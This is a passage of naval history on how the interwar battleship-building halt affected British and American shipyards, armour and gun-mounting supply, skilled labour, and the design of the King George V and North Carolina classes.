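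Britain had the same carrier quota and right to convert ships as the United States, and it began with more carriers than any other country. But after laying down the *Hermes* in 1918, it did not start another purpose-built carrier until 1935. Its converted ships carried far fewer planes than the American ones. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the period, and British crews usually kept their planes in the hangar rather than on deck. France had one slow carrier and made little progress. If the treaty had been the main cause of the carrier's rise, the British and French navies should have gained more from it.

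The treaty probably had its greatest effect on timing in the United States and Japan. Without it, both navies would have spent heavily on battleships and battlecruisers in the 1920s and found it harder to pay for a carrier of any size. After the two conversions, Congress approved only one carrier, the *Ranger*, before 1933. Without the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, American officers would probably still have developed carrier tactics, but they would have practised on the *Langley* until 1934.

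## The King George V class and Britain's restart

The navy had to order battleships by the middle of 1936 for British yards to lay them down on the day the halt ended, so its designers began work in 1933. Naval Gazing calls their first requirements curiously retrograde. The ship was to have four twin turrets, torpedo tubes and a speed of only 23 knots. It would carry 12-inch guns, the limit Britain hoped other powers would accept, but its armour had to resist 16-inch shells. The government did not approve a new battleship programme until May 1934, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website.

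The designers then changed most of the plan. In late 1934 they adopted a four-gun turret for the versions with 14-inch guns, because a ship with three of these turrets was 1,200 tons lighter than one with four three-gun turrets. In mid-1935 they chose a faster ship. Each of the other European naval powers was building two battleships that could make about 30 knots, and the new British ships might have to serve until the 1960s. In October 1935 the Admiralty settled on the 14-inch gun, five months before Britain signed the treaty that set this limit.

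### Why the guns came before the hull

In the early 1930s the admiral in charge of procurement called large guns "invariably the limiting factor" in building any warship. Chatfield, by then First Sea Lord, made a similar point in an October 1935 memorandum quoted by Miller. He warned that new guns and mountings took years to design, so a country that started in secret would have a lead its rivals could not quickly close.

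The work had to follow a fixed order. The calibre came first because it determined the size of the shell and the force of the recoil. Ordnance designers could then draw the gun, and manufacturers could build and test one. Draughtsmen designed the mounting around the gun and its shell, including the hoists, rammers and valves. The hull designers needed the mounting's weight and width to work out how strongly to build the ship beneath it. The mounting works ordered and machined forgings, then assembled the mounting in a pit for testing. A shipyard did not need the finished mounting until after the launch, two or three years after it laid the keel, but designing and building the mounting could easily take longer.

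To have ships ready in 1940, the Admiralty needed to order guns by the end of 1935, but the powers did not sign the new treaty until March 1936. Even then, the treaty's 14-inch gun limit could return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not joined by April 1937. Waiting to find out would have delayed the start of detailed design by eighteen months. Ordering 16-inch guns early would have wasted work if the lower limit held.

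The Americans got round the problem by designing a ship whose four-gun 14-inch turrets could be replaced with three-gun 16-inch ones during construction. Navy General Board reports that the British rejected this approach because they would have had to give up other features to stay within 35,000 tons.

Instead of switching to 16-inch guns, the British made a smaller change that still delayed the ships. In early March 1936 the design had twelve guns in three four-gun turrets and was 450 tons over the limit. The Board of Admiralty then decided to improve the protection, partly by raising the armoured deck one level. This would keep the ship more stable if it flooded and leave less of it exposed to bombs. To save weight, the designers reduced the second turret from four guns to two. Draughtsmen had been working on the four-gun mounting since October 1935, but nobody had started a two-gun version.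 Naval Gazing estimates that this delayed the ships by nine months. The new mounting used the same gun and shell, so switching to 16-inch guns at that stage would almost certainly have taken longer.

The Admiralty still wanted 16-inch guns for the three battleships it planned to begin in 1937, and it had to order the guns by late 1936. Nobody expected Japan to accept the 14-inch limit, but Japanese diplomats would not confirm their country's refusal before the deadline. There were also too few skilled draughtsmen to prepare 16-inch designs in time, so the Admiralty ordered three more ships with the 14-inch mountings it had already designed. The shortage of draughtsmen might have forced this choice even if Japan had answered earlier.

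### Five ships and five yards

In January 1936 the Admiralty planned for ten new battleships in five years, according to Navy General Board. On 29 July Hoare announced the first two orders in Parliament (Phillips, 2016, *Kings and Battleships*). They went to Vickers-Armstrongs on the Tyne and Cammell Laird at Birkenhead. The Clyde yards complained that they had received nothing. Lithgow, who ran the scheme for closing surplus yards and also owned Fairfield by then, blamed politics. Each of the five private yards able to build a battleship eventually received one order.

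Fairfield had nearly gone out of business a year before. In 1935 a shipping company defaulted on £133,000 it owed the yard, which had already reached the limit of its £200,000 overdraft. Lithgow bought Fairfield for £245,000 and kept it open. Miller suspects he was acting on what he had learned as a secret government adviser on arms supply, though the evidence is circumstantial. Early in 1936 Lithgow also took control of Beardmore, one of the three remaining armour makers. Government inspectors had found Beardmore in such a poor state that they suggested leaving it out of estimates of national capacity. Britain therefore came close to restarting with four battleship yards and two armour makers.

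| Ship | Builder | Laid down | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* | Vickers-Armstrongs, Tyne | January 1937 | October 1940 |
| *Prince of Wales* | Cammell Laird, Birkenhead | January 1937 | January 1941 |
| *Duke of York* | John Brown, Clydebank | May 1937 | Late 1941 |
| *Howe* | Fairfield, Govan | June 1937 | August 1942 |
| *Anson* | Swan Hunter, Wallsend | July 1937 | Mid-1942 |

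The first two dates of entry into service are commissioning dates, and the date for the *Howe* is her completion on 20 August, according to Navy General Board. Miller has the last of the five in service by June 1942. The builders had promised the class for 1940, but the Admiralty had to extend that deadline by almost six months. The last three ships also missed the later date.

The *King George V* took three years and nine months to build, nine months longer than the Washington treaty's tables assumed. Naval Gazing estimates that the two-gun turret caused a delay of the same length. If that estimate is right and nothing else would have held the ship up, the first British battleship after the halt could have been finished in about three years.

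The later ships provide less clear evidence because the war interrupted their construction. In October 1939, for example, the Admiralty briefly stopped work on the *Howe*. Fairfield launched her in April 1940, less than three years after laying her down, but then took another 28 months to finish her.

### Too few gun mountings

The five ships needed fifteen main mountings, ten with four guns and five with two, and all of them had to come from Vickers-Armstrongs, the only maker left. Navy General Board puts national capacity in early 1939 at seven triple 16-inch mountings a year. At that rate, fifteen mountings of similar size would have taken a little over two years, but capacity had by then been expanding for several years. Vickers-Armstrongs spent £100,000 on new naval plant in 1935 and had spent a total of £750,000 by 1938.

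The battleships also competed with the rest of the fleet for gun-making capacity. In March 1937 Lord Weir, a Scottish engineering manufacturer who advised the Cabinet on industry, calculated that the navy would need at least 450 guns and mountings of all kinds by 1940, including those for old ships being rearmed. In October Sir Reginald Henderson, the admiral in charge of procurement, told officials that extra slipways would not help, because for the next three years Britain could not finish all the planned ships with their full number of guns.

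Vickers-Armstrongs could not pass much of the work to other firms quickly either. Beardmore had a quarter of the orders for naval and anti-aircraft guns, but by September 1937 ministers feared that delays there would set the programme back at least six months. They sent Weir to speak to his friend Lithgow. Weir reported that Lithgow was spending £2 million on the plant and was at the works five days a week. Officials also looked at using Beardmore's old shipyard at Dalmuir to make mountings, but it no longer had any machinery, and machine-tool makers already had a long backlog.

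The shortage also affected cruiser design. The Admiralty wanted seven twin turrets on its *Fiji*-class cruisers but had to accept four triple ones, because it did not have enough mountings even for the previous cruiser class. Navies had been building cruisers throughout the halt, so the missing battleship orders cannot be the only cause of this shortage. However, restarting battleship construction did add a large new demand to an industry with little spare capacity.

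### Armour at home and from Czechoslovakia

The armour makers were better placed to expand. In 1934 the Admiralty agreed to pay the three firms more per ton if they kept enough plant to make 18,000 tons a year between them. Each *King George V* needed roughly 12,500 tons of armour, so the five ships would have used all that capacity for about three and a half years, leaving nothing for cruisers or aircraft carriers.

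In the summer of 1936 the Admiralty asked Beardmore to double its armour capacity to 9,000 tons a year. Work began that October, and by December the Treasury had spent £143,580 there on the armour plant, foundries and howitzer works. It also paid to enlarge the Atlas works in Sheffield, which had once belonged to John Brown. Lithgow had turned down an interest-free loan for Beardmore because he expected new plant to have little commercial value after 1940 and wanted the state to pay for all of it. He also won permission to use the plant for other customers. After the 1920s, armour makers did not want to pay for more plant that might stand idle.

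The new plant came too late to prevent shortages. Shipyards warned that they did not have enough armour to finish their ships, and the Admiralty sent instructions on how to store unfinished vessels until the missing parts arrived. Navy General Board lists armour production among the causes of the *King George V* class's delays by 1939.

The Admiralty therefore ordered more than 10,000 tons of armour from the Vítkovice steelworks in Czechoslovakia in 1938. Much of it was for aircraft carriers and cruisers, which left British plant freer to make the thicker battleship plate. Germany occupied the area in March 1939. Part of the order still reached Britain before the war began, but the Admiralty could not rely on getting any more. Britain had once made enough armour for the world's largest navy, and the order shows that it could replace some of that lost capacity by buying from a country with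 plant to spare. Turret mountings would have been harder to buy abroad because they had to fit British guns, shells and hulls.

### Skilled labour

In November 1935 the officials planning rearmament estimated that the three armed services would need about 120,000 extra skilled or semi-skilled workers. Weir considered skilled labour the most serious shortage, especially for precision work such as guns and mountings. In his March 1936 survey of industry, he reported that shipbuilding had few empty slipways and was already using nearly all its skilled workers. Makers of machine tools were already short of workers, which slowed every other firm's expansion.

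Training could not quickly make up the shortage of workers. Most firms took on apprentices only after they had orders, and an apprenticeship lasted around five years. A boy who started when John Brown laid down the *Duke of York* would still have been learning his trade when she entered service. In July 1937 a committee of shipbuilders and officials found plenty of empty berths in merchant yards but too few people to work in them. It advised against reopening the yards that National Shipbuilders Security had closed, because any extra workers would be more useful in yards that were already open.

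Government policy made the shortage worse. Until March 1938 the Cabinet insisted that rearmament should not disturb normal business. In February 1937 it agreed to lay down some ships later than planned to avoid emergency measures to find labour. Shipyards were also free to take civilian work. John Brown was building the liner *Queen Elizabeth* and the battleship *Duke of York* at Clydebank at the same time, and the two ships needed many of the same trades.

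Miller blames the Cabinet more than the industry for these shortages. Its advisers had been warning about guns, mountings and armour since the early 1930s, and he argues that even modest orders in 1934 would have paid for new plant and apprentices. In his view, the halt damaged the industry, but the government then wasted two or three years when it could have repaired some of the damage. Miller acknowledges that ministers faced tight budgets and a public that still hoped for disarmament, but neither stopped the Admiralty from paying the armour makers to keep capacity in 1934.

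Delays to smaller warships also suggest that the holiday was only part of the problem. Britain had ordered destroyers in most years since the mid-1920s, but by 1938 a large destroyer was taking as long to build as a First World War battleship. Yards were short of guns and workers for both destroyers and battleships. Prices are even less useful as evidence of the holiday's effects. Wages and material costs had risen by perhaps 15 to 20 per cent by early 1938, while profit margins on naval work had roughly doubled to more than 30 per cent. The Warshipbuilders' Committee did not include battleships in its rota, but its members successfully fixed other prices, so it is hard to tell how much of any price increase came from lost efficiency.

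### The quadruple turret

The new 14-inch gun was sound. The fast, light shell of the *Nelson* had been disappointing, so the navy went back to a lower muzzle velocity, as NavWeaps explains. The mounting gave much more trouble. It had more than 3,000 working parts and weighed 1,550 tons, according to an Admiralty handbook summarised by NavWeaps. It was slightly heavier than the *Nelson*'s three-gun mounting, although its guns were smaller.

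Much of the turrets' complexity came from the effort to keep fire away from the magazines. Shells started in a fixed room deep in the ship but had to enter hoists that turned with the guns. A ring between the two stayed fixed to the ship while the crew loaded it, then turned with the turret while they passed shells to the hoists. Designers made parts of the hoists fit tightly to keep out flame, but left too little clearance, so the hoists jammed. In heavy seas the hull also bent enough to distort the structure under the turrets, which sometimes stopped the turrets from turning.

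These faults had serious consequences in May 1941. The navy had commissioned the *Prince of Wales* in January, but her turrets were not ready until the spring and her crew had little time to practise. She sailed to intercept the German battleship *Bismarck* with Vickers-Armstrongs workmen still on board to deal with the defects. On 24 May she and the *Hood* met the *Bismarck* in the Denmark Strait, between Iceland and Greenland. One gun in the forward turret failed after the first salvo, and others failed to fire in some later salvos. She fired 55 of the 74 shells her guns should have fired.

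After the *Hood* blew up, the *Prince of Wales* turned away. As she heeled over, a shell slid out of place in her rear turret and jammed the ring, which stopped all four of its guns from firing. She had hit the *Bismarck* three times, and one hit made the German ship lose so much fuel that her admiral gave up his raid and headed for France. On 27 May the *King George V* helped sink the *Bismarck*, but lost the use of one four-gun turret for part of the action.

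### Lost skill or other causes

The drawing offices had not designed a battleship turret for more than ten years, and when they began again they had too few draughtsmen. This shortage in 1936 is the clearest evidence that the building halt had weakened them. Because of the halt, there was also no intermediate class in which to try a four-gun turret before a war.

Lost practice does not explain all of the faults, since the *Nelson*'s mountings, designed by men in full practice, had also needed years of repairs. The change to a two-gun turret in 1936 gave an overstretched office a second mounting to draw, and Naval Gazing suggests this may have contributed to the faults in action. In the *Prince of Wales*, any effect must have been indirect, because her worst failures were in the four-gun turrets. The Board made the change because it wanted more armour, and the treaty limit, rather than the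 ten years without orders, forced it to give something up in return.

The *Prince of Wales* also fought before she was ready. In peacetime, the navy would have spent months firing her guns and correcting faults first. Navy General Board argues that the class has a poor reputation largely because Britain sent its new ships into combat sooner than other countries did, and notes that new American and German battleships also had early problems. But the *King George V* had been in service for more than seven months when she met the *Bismarck*, and her turrets still failed.

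In December 1943 the *Duke of York* sank the German battleship *Scharnhorst* off northern Norway. The British ship had been in service for two years, and the navy had corrected the worst defects in her turrets. Her fire was very accurate, but her guns fired less than 70 per cent of the shells they could have fired. Crew mistakes caused some of the failures to fire, and mechanical faults caused others. An unfinished ship and an untrained crew therefore explain part of what happened in the Denmark Strait, but the mounting was still difficult to operate after both problems were solved. Most likely, the designers attempted too much in one step, with little recent practice and no time to test the result.

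### The *Lion* class and the *Vanguard*

The 16-inch ships the Admiralty had wanted in 1937 became the *Lion* class. In June 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised the treaty limit to 45,000 tons, but the British design stayed at about 40,500. Chatfield had warned that a 45,000-ton ship would probably be too wide for the navy's home docks. The Admiralty ordered the *Lion* and the *Temeraire* in February 1939, and they were laid down that summer. The Admiralty planned two more for the following year's programme and hoped for up to six in all.

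Each ship would carry three mountings, so an annual output of seven was enough for two ships. Building a third every year would require nine, and the Admiralty's only obvious way to get them was to refit an ordnance works at Scotstoun in Glasgow. Navy General Board reports that this could have increased output to ten. English Electric had disposed of the works after the First World War, and Harland and Wolff now owned it.

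A naval store at Devonport offered a quicker source of turrets. It held the four twin 15-inch mountings from the *Courageous* and the *Glorious*, which dated from 1915–17. In April 1937 officials suggested using them in an extra battleship. The Admiralty revived the idea in early 1939, when it concluded that its programme was too small to match Germany, Italy and Japan together. With the old mountings, it could build another ship without taking turrets meant for the *Lion* class. For the new ship, the *Vanguard*, designers drew a longer hull with four turrets and kept much of the *Lion*'s machinery and layout.

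Old mountings still needed work. When Vickers-Armstrongs contracted in 1939 to recondition some 13.5-inch mountings for Turkey, the first was due after 15 months and the last after 24, according to NavWeaps. But reconditioning required few new drawings and forgings, which were among the hardest things to obtain.

War changed the navy's priorities, and in October 1939 the Admiralty suspended both *Lions*. Work later resumed, but when it stopped again in May 1940 the yards had assembled only 218 tons of steel for the *Lion* and 121 for the *Temeraire*. The government cancelled both ships in April 1943, when it was giving priority to light aircraft carriers. Of the ten battleships in the 1936 plan, Britain had begun seven and finished five.

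The *Vanguard* survived because Churchill wanted her. In March 1941, as prime minister, he called her the only capital ship that could arrive in 1943, or at any time before 1945. John Brown received the plans that month and gave her the yard number it had meant for one of the *Lions*. The stored turrets removed the first obstacle, but the yard still had to find workers when the navy also needed carriers, escorts and repairs. The *Vanguard* did not enter service until 1946, after the war had ended.

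The five *King George V*s were more successful as a restart. The rush that the Admiralty's staff had predicted in 1921 came in 1937, when Britain laid down five battleships within seven months. It finished all of them during the war and lost only the *Prince of Wales*, which Japanese aircraft sank in December 1941. Naval Gazing argues that it is hard to see how Britain could have done much better in the circumstances, since correcting the ships' weaknesses would have delayed them further. But none of the five was ready when war began in September 1939, so the newest battleships in the fleet were still the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*.

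## American yards, design offices and the North Carolina class

The building holiday stopped more work in the United States than in Britain. Seven American yards, three private and four owned by the navy, had thirteen capital ships under construction, while British yards had barely begun four.

| Yard | Owner | Capital ships stopped in 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Newport News, Virginia | Private | *Iowa*, *Constellation*, *Ranger* |
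| New York Shipbuilding, Camden | Private | *Washington*, *Saratoga* |
| Bethlehem, Quincy | Private | *Massachusetts*, *Lexington* |
| Brooklyn | Navy | *South Dakota*, *Indiana* |
| Philadelphia | Navy | *Constitution*, *United States* |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Navy | *North Carolina* |
| Mare Island, California | Navy | *Montana* |

The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* became aircraft carriers. Of the other eleven, the *Washington* was closest to completion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*, she was nearly 76 per cent finished when work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed. The navy used her hull to test weapons and protection, then sank her as a gunnery target in November 1924.

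The workforce at the Brooklyn yard fell from 16,704 in December 1918 to 3,641 in August 1922, about a thousand fewer than in 1915, according to Columbia University's *A Worker's History of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, 1925-1945*. The treaty caused only part of this fall. The navy had already cut the working week in its yards from six days to five in July 1921 to spread out the available work. After scrapping its two battleships, Brooklyn did only repairs and maintenance until it laid down the cruiser *Pensacola* in 1926.

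### Which private yards survived

The private yards could not survive on repairs and needed orders for new ships, because the navy sent most of its repair and reconstruction work to its own yards. Carroll (2024), in *Ship Shaping*, a study of American naval politics in the 1930s, puts the value of all naval repairs at private yards between 1920 and 1939 at only $1.87 million. Bassoli (2022), in *Preparation and Execution*, a review of Thomas Heinrich's industrial history *Warship Builders*, writes that private builders turned to merchant ships, then lost that market too in the Depression.

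Carroll, citing Heinrich, reports that only six of the 54 yards opened to meet First World War demand stayed active between the wars. Half of the older yards closed or stopped building new ships, and some turned to making railway cars. Most of the wartime yards had built merchant ships for an emergency, so they would probably have closed even if battleship building had continued.

The best-known yard to close was William Cramp and Sons in Philadelphia, which had built battleships before the war. It had no capital ship under construction in 1922, so the treaty cancelled none of its contracts. It finished the last of five cruisers for the navy in 1925 and the liner *Malolo* in 1927, then closed until the government paid to reopen it in 1940. The treaty may have hurt Cramp indirectly by removing the chance of a battleship order and leaving larger yards to compete with it for merchant ships.

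Newport News, New York Shipbuilding and Bethlehem survived on a mixture of work. Newport News refitted the liner *Leviathan* in 1922–23, built new liners and made water turbines for hydroelectric dams. New York Shipbuilding worked on the *Saratoga* until 1927 and later built the liners *Manhattan* and *Washington*. Bethlehem's yard at Quincy built the *Lexington* and then three liners for the Pacific. Its parent, a large steel company, could also support it through a bad year. From 1928 Congress encouraged liner building with low-interest loans.

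All three also built cruisers, which were very profitable. A Senate committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, collected the companies' figures for seven ships ordered between 1927 and 1930. U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) gives the results:

| Builder | Ship | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport News | *Augusta* and *Houston* | $2.80 million each | 35% |
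| Newport News | *Ranger* (carrier) | $3.05 million | 23.1% |
| New York Shipbuilding | *Chester* | $2.95 million | 36.9% |
| New York Shipbuilding | *Indianapolis* | $3.01 million | 33.4% |
| Bethlehem | *Northampton* | $2.20 million | 25.4% |
| Bethlehem | *Portland* | $2.06 million | 21.8% |

The seven ships earned their builders about $18.9 million. The committee thought the three companies had avoided competing with one another, and wrote in its report that if they had not talked about their bids, "there was telepathy". Carroll writes that the committee found navy officials had known about the arrangement over the first cruisers and even encouraged it, because they cared more about preserving shipyards than about low prices. As in Britain, high prices on smaller warships worked as an unofficial subsidy.

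The exact profits are uncertain. The committee had too few accountants to check the companies' figures, and the shipbuilders' trade association published estimates about a third of the committee's. Nye also wanted the government to take over arms production. But even at much lower profits, cruisers would have been valuable to yards that had few other customers.

Much of the shortage of naval work came from American policy rather than the treaty, which did not limit the number of cruisers. In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight cruisers but at first funded only two. The United States built 40 warships between 1920 and 1932, while Britain built 148 and Japan 104, according to a Columbia University count that seems to leave out ships ordered during the war.

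### Public works money

American warship building recovered about four years before the first new battleship. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, a U.S. Senate publication, dates the navy's "awakening" to 1932–36. The first money came from a programme to reduce unemployment. Naval officers had proposed paying for warships as public works in 1932, but President Herbert Hoover's administration refused. Rear Admiral Emory Land, the navy's chief constructor, thought private yards were at "starvation point" and would lose their skilled workers. He and Representative Carl Vinson of Georgia, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, persuaded the next president, Franklin Roosevelt, to fund warships this way.

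On 17 June 1933, the day after the National Industrial Recovery Act passed, Roosevelt gave the navy $238 million for 32 ships. Time listed them as four cruisers, twenty destroyers, two carriers, four submarines and two gunboats. Harold Ickes, who soon took charge of the public works programme, opposed spending its money on the navy. His officials wanted to create many jobs quickly, but shipbuilding needed skilled workers and a lot of capital. In June 1934 Roosevelt again approved naval money himself, this time $40 million.

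That money paid for the first twenty ships of the larger programme set out in the Vinson-Trammell Act, which Roosevelt had signed on 27 March 1934. The act authorised 65 destroyers, 30 submarines, one aircraft carrier and 1,184 aircraft, and approved six cruisers left over from an earlier programme, according to Columbia University's *The New Deal Yard, 1933*. The navy was to start the ships within three years and finish them by 1942. Alternate ships had to go to government yards, and the act capped private builders' profits at 10 per cent. The act did not fund the ships, but it meant their supporters no longer had to win approval for each group every year.

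Carroll gives the navy's spending on new and replacement ships. Each fiscal year ended in June.

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Emergency funds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | $43.0 million | $28.5 million | $71.5 million |
| 1935 | $38.9 million | $98.8 million | $137.7 million |
| 1936 | $78.9 million | $108.0 million | $186.9 million |
| 1937 | $152.8 million | $35.1 million | $187.9 million |

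Emergency funds supplied 46 per cent of the money over the four years and most of it in 1935 and 1936. By February 1939 the public works programme had helped pay for 60 naval ships, according to the Kermit Project.

The 1933 programme created around 20,000 jobs in shipbuilding districts. Employment at Brooklyn rose from 3,538 in March 1933 to 7,629 in June 1937, more than doubling before the yard began a battleship. In the same period the navy's civilian workforce outside its Washington headquarters grew from about 47,000 to 68,000.

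Most of the Vinson-Trammell ships were small, however. The Bath and Federal yards each received eleven destroyers, while New York Shipbuilding, which could build a battleship, received one cruiser. Congressmen also protected the navy's yards at Boston and Charleston, South Carolina, which the navy considered unnecessary for shipbuilding. Boston received twelve destroyers and Charleston six. Carroll argues that this raised the cost of each ship but preserved yards that the country later needed in the war.

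### Skilled workers and draughtsmen

The yards had plenty of applicants, but experienced shipbuilders were scarce. In one week of February 1935, about 15,000 men applied to the Brooklyn yard for work as helpers. That October, the government raised the maximum hiring age from 45 to 55 for shipfitters and for loftsmen, who drew the parts of a hull at full size. The change suggests that many people who knew these trades had learned them before the treaty.

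Hiring rules made the shortage worse. Brooklyn had taken no applications from machinists since the end of 1930. It advertised again in the summer of 1934 and attracted 700 applicants, but needed eight months to grade them and draw up a list. In the meantime it trained 128 temporary machinists, whom the rules then required it to dismiss. The yard also lost workers because work was uneven. In June 1935 the electrical shop laid off about three-quarters of its staff because no ship was ready for wiring, and rotated some of the others through unpaid leave to avoid losing them.

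The design offices had been busier. In 1929 the navy set up a Central Drafting Office at Brooklyn to turn approved designs into detailed working plans. It drew or adapted plans for cruisers, gunboats and, under the Vinson-Trammell Act, all 33 destroyers built in navy yards. In 1937 the navy merged the office into the Brooklyn yard's planning division and made the yard responsible for the plans of both new battleships, except those for the turrets, which went to Philadelphia. The navy still had too few draughtsmen, so it raised the age limit for hiring them to 60.

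The navy could therefore draw on people who had recently turned complicated designs into finished ships. Destroyer work gave draughtsmen no practice with foot-thick armour, but it required them to fit powerful machinery, wiring and pipes into a small hull and control the total weight.

### Fifty possible battleships

The General Board started planning the new battleships in May 1935. Its members knew that the ships could not exceed 35,000 tons but could not agree on what to give up to meet the limit. Over the next year and a half they considered about fifty designs, a few of which show the choices:

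| Design | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine 14-inch | 30 | About 32,000 tons, with all its turrets forward |
| C | Eight 16-inch | 30.5 | More than 1,000 tons over the limit |
| F | Eight 14-inch | – | Half battleship, half carrier, with ten bombers |
| K | Nine 14-inch | 30 | Well armoured, but with no weight to spare |
| VII | Twelve 14-inch | 22 | Only slightly faster than the old battleships |
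| XVI | Twelve 14-inch | 27 | The basis of the ships the navy built |
| XVI-C | Nine 14-inch | About 30 | The General Board's choice |

Roosevelt reportedly liked design F, but its aircraft needed floats, which would have made them inferior to ordinary carrier planes. Many officers wanted speed, partly to escort carriers and partly to catch Japan's fast *Kongō*-class battleships.

Design XVI, finished in August 1936, had serious weaknesses. Model tests showed that at high speed the waves along the hull would expose parts of the side below the armour, including the area beside the magazines. Deepening the armour near the bow and stern would have put the ship over the limit, and adding patches around the magazines could have weakened its torpedo defence. The General Board did not consider the design "a true battleship" and preferred XVI-C, which had fewer guns but more speed and thicker armour.

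Reeves, the admiral behind the *Saratoga*'s raid on the Panama Canal, objected that XVI-C was still too slow to operate with 33-knot carriers and too weakly armed to justify its cost. He proposed a revised version of XVI with more underwater protection and armour around the magazines. Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, chose it over the Board's objections. American designers had usually put protection first, but the new ships gave up both armour and speed for firepower.

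The designers also stretched the weight rules, as the British had with the *Nelson*. They provided space for about 100 shells for each main gun but did not count all of that ammunition towards the 35,000 tons. By 1942 the *North Carolina*'s standard displacement was 36,600 tons. Welding the hull instead of riveting it could have made its structure about 10 per cent lighter, but the yards welded only about 30 per cent of the ship because welding cost more and took longer.

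### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

American negotiators had insisted that the 1936 London treaty include an "escalator clause", which would allow 16-inch guns again if Japan or Italy had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Standley therefore required the four-gun 14-inch turrets to be interchangeable with three-gun 16-inch turrets, so the navy could settle the rest of the design before choosing the size of the guns.

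Japan rejected the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, but Roosevelt did not want the United States to be the first country to adopt a larger gun. Reeves argued that foreign battleships would have thicker armour, which 14-inch shells might not penetrate. He pointed out that some battleships at Jutland had survived ten or twenty hits from large guns, while battlecruisers had blown up after three to seven hits because shells had reached their magazines or turrets. On 4 June Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, again offered to keep the limit if Japan would accept it. Japan wanted equal numbers of battleships in return, which Britain and the United States refused.

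The navy ordered the *North Carolina* and the *Washington* with 14-inch guns on 24 June. On 10 July Roosevelt changed the armament to nine 16-inch guns per ship. The first keel was more than three months away, so the change required no rebuilding. Britain had ordered its first new battleships almost a year earlier and kept the 14-inch gun.

The new gun fired a 2,700-pound armour-piercing shell, about a third heavier than the *Nelson*'s. It was an improved version of the gun in the *West Virginia* class, so its designers had built on what their predecessors knew before the halt.

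The North Carolina-class ships were unusually well armed for their size, with 16-inch guns, but their armour was still meant to resist 14-inch shells. Under the revised design, the magazines were supposed to be safe from 14-inch shells at ranges from 19,000 to 30,000 yards. Closer shells might pierce the side, and more distant ones could fall steeply enough to pierce the deck. The safe zone was narrower at both ends against 16-inch shells, but there was no weight left for thicker armour. The completed ships had 12 inches of side armour, sloped at 15 degrees, and a main armoured deck about 5 inches thick.

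### Why the navy yards won the orders

The navy first planned to build one ship in a government yard and ask private companies to bid for the other. It opened the bids on 17 June 1937. Two of the three private bidders asked for between $46 million and $50 million. The third, Newport News, would not quote a fixed price and offered to build a ship for cost plus 3.5 per cent, which the navy rejected. The government yards at Brooklyn and Philadelphia estimated about $37 million each. A week later Roosevelt gave one battleship to each yard.

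U.S. Senate investigators had already concluded that navy yards were cheaper, by about $2.1 million for a cruiser in 1927 and about $1.8 million in 1929. But a navy yard did not have to earn a profit and did not lose money if its estimate was too low, so the $37 million figure and the private bids did not carry the same risk.

Labour laws also affected the bids. The Walsh-Healey Act of June 1936 required firms with government contracts to pay at least the prevailing wage, and overtime after forty hours a week. Private yards said this would raise their costs, and some threatened not to bid for naval work. By then they also had more merchant orders and depended less on naval work than in 1933. The high bids of 1937 are therefore weak evidence that private yards had lost the ability to build battleships.

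The decision nearly ruined New York Shipbuilding, which had lost both the *Washington* of 1922 and the chance to build her successor. Local politicians asked Roosevelt to move the *North Carolina* to Camden, but he refused because of the price. The yard won two destroyer tenders in December 1937, but by 1938 it was in danger of closing and dispersing 5,300 workers, even though battleship building had resumed. Its supporters sent Roosevelt a petition from Camden schoolchildren. The yard then received the order for the next battleship, the *South Dakota*.

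### Steel, armour and guns

The first shortage of materials arose from a dispute over the Walsh-Healey Act, not from a lack of furnaces. The largest steel companies objected to the act and refused to bid for government work. For a time the navy could not buy the 18 million pounds of steel, about 8,000 tons, that it needed for six destroyers and three submarines. The companies gave in by March 1937 and bid for the first part of a $25 million order. Columbia University suggests they may have changed their minds because the government was considering reopening its own steel plate works in West Virginia, which it had begun building during the First World War but never completed.

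When the navy designed the North Carolina class, American factories could make armour plates no thicker than 16 inches. By 1939, within two years of the first battleship orders, they could make 18-inch plates. Using these would have delayed completion of the first two ships by six to eight months, so the navy kept the original thickness for their turret faces.

Armour was also expensive. The Senate committee listed profits of 42.7 to 57.9 per cent on three of Carnegie's armour contracts, compared with 18 to 28 per cent on some of Bethlehem's gun forgings. The United States still had its three pre-treaty heavy armour makers, so it had kept more of its suppliers than Britain, but the navy had to accept high prices from the few companies that could do the work.

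Heavy guns seem to have caused fewer problems. The Vinson-Trammell Act had reserved naval gun production for government arsenals, which gave the navy's gun factory steady work on smaller weapons. The battleships were built slowly mainly because of the trouble over materials, the change of gun and the need to lengthen and strengthen the slipways. The navy had done little to prepare its yards. Its main programme to improve them began only in 1938, with about $20 million, after Brooklyn had laid down the *North Carolina*.

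### Where the faults came from

The weak armour resulted mainly from the treaty's weight limit. In 1935 designers tried to protect some early versions against the new heavy 16-inch shell, and two of those came out nearly 5,000 tons over the limit. The designers knew what armour was needed but could not fit it within the limit. The late change of gun made the problem more obvious, but an extra year of design practice would not have reduced the weight of the armour required.

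The *North Carolina*'s engines were a clear advance on those of the *West Virginia* class, with 121,000 horsepower compared with about 29,000, and the ship could make 28 knots instead of 21. American firms had struggled to make large gears for warships before the treaty, but the new ships had geared turbines. Their boilers worked at 575 pounds per square inch. The navy had introduced higher steam pressures in its destroyers, whose builders had kept working through the halt in battleships. But the designers of the new ships raised the steam pressure and temperature too late for the turbines to take full advantage.

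The most troublesome fault was vibration. The navy commissioned the *North Carolina* in April 1941, but her propeller shafts shook so badly that she could not begin active service. The *Washington* had the same problem. The inner two of each ship's four shafts ran through skegs, large fins at the bottom of the hull. Skegs strengthened the stern, and in early model tests they appeared to reduce water resistance. At full size they contributed to severe vibration, especially near the rear equipment for aiming the main guns, and this equipment needed extra braces.

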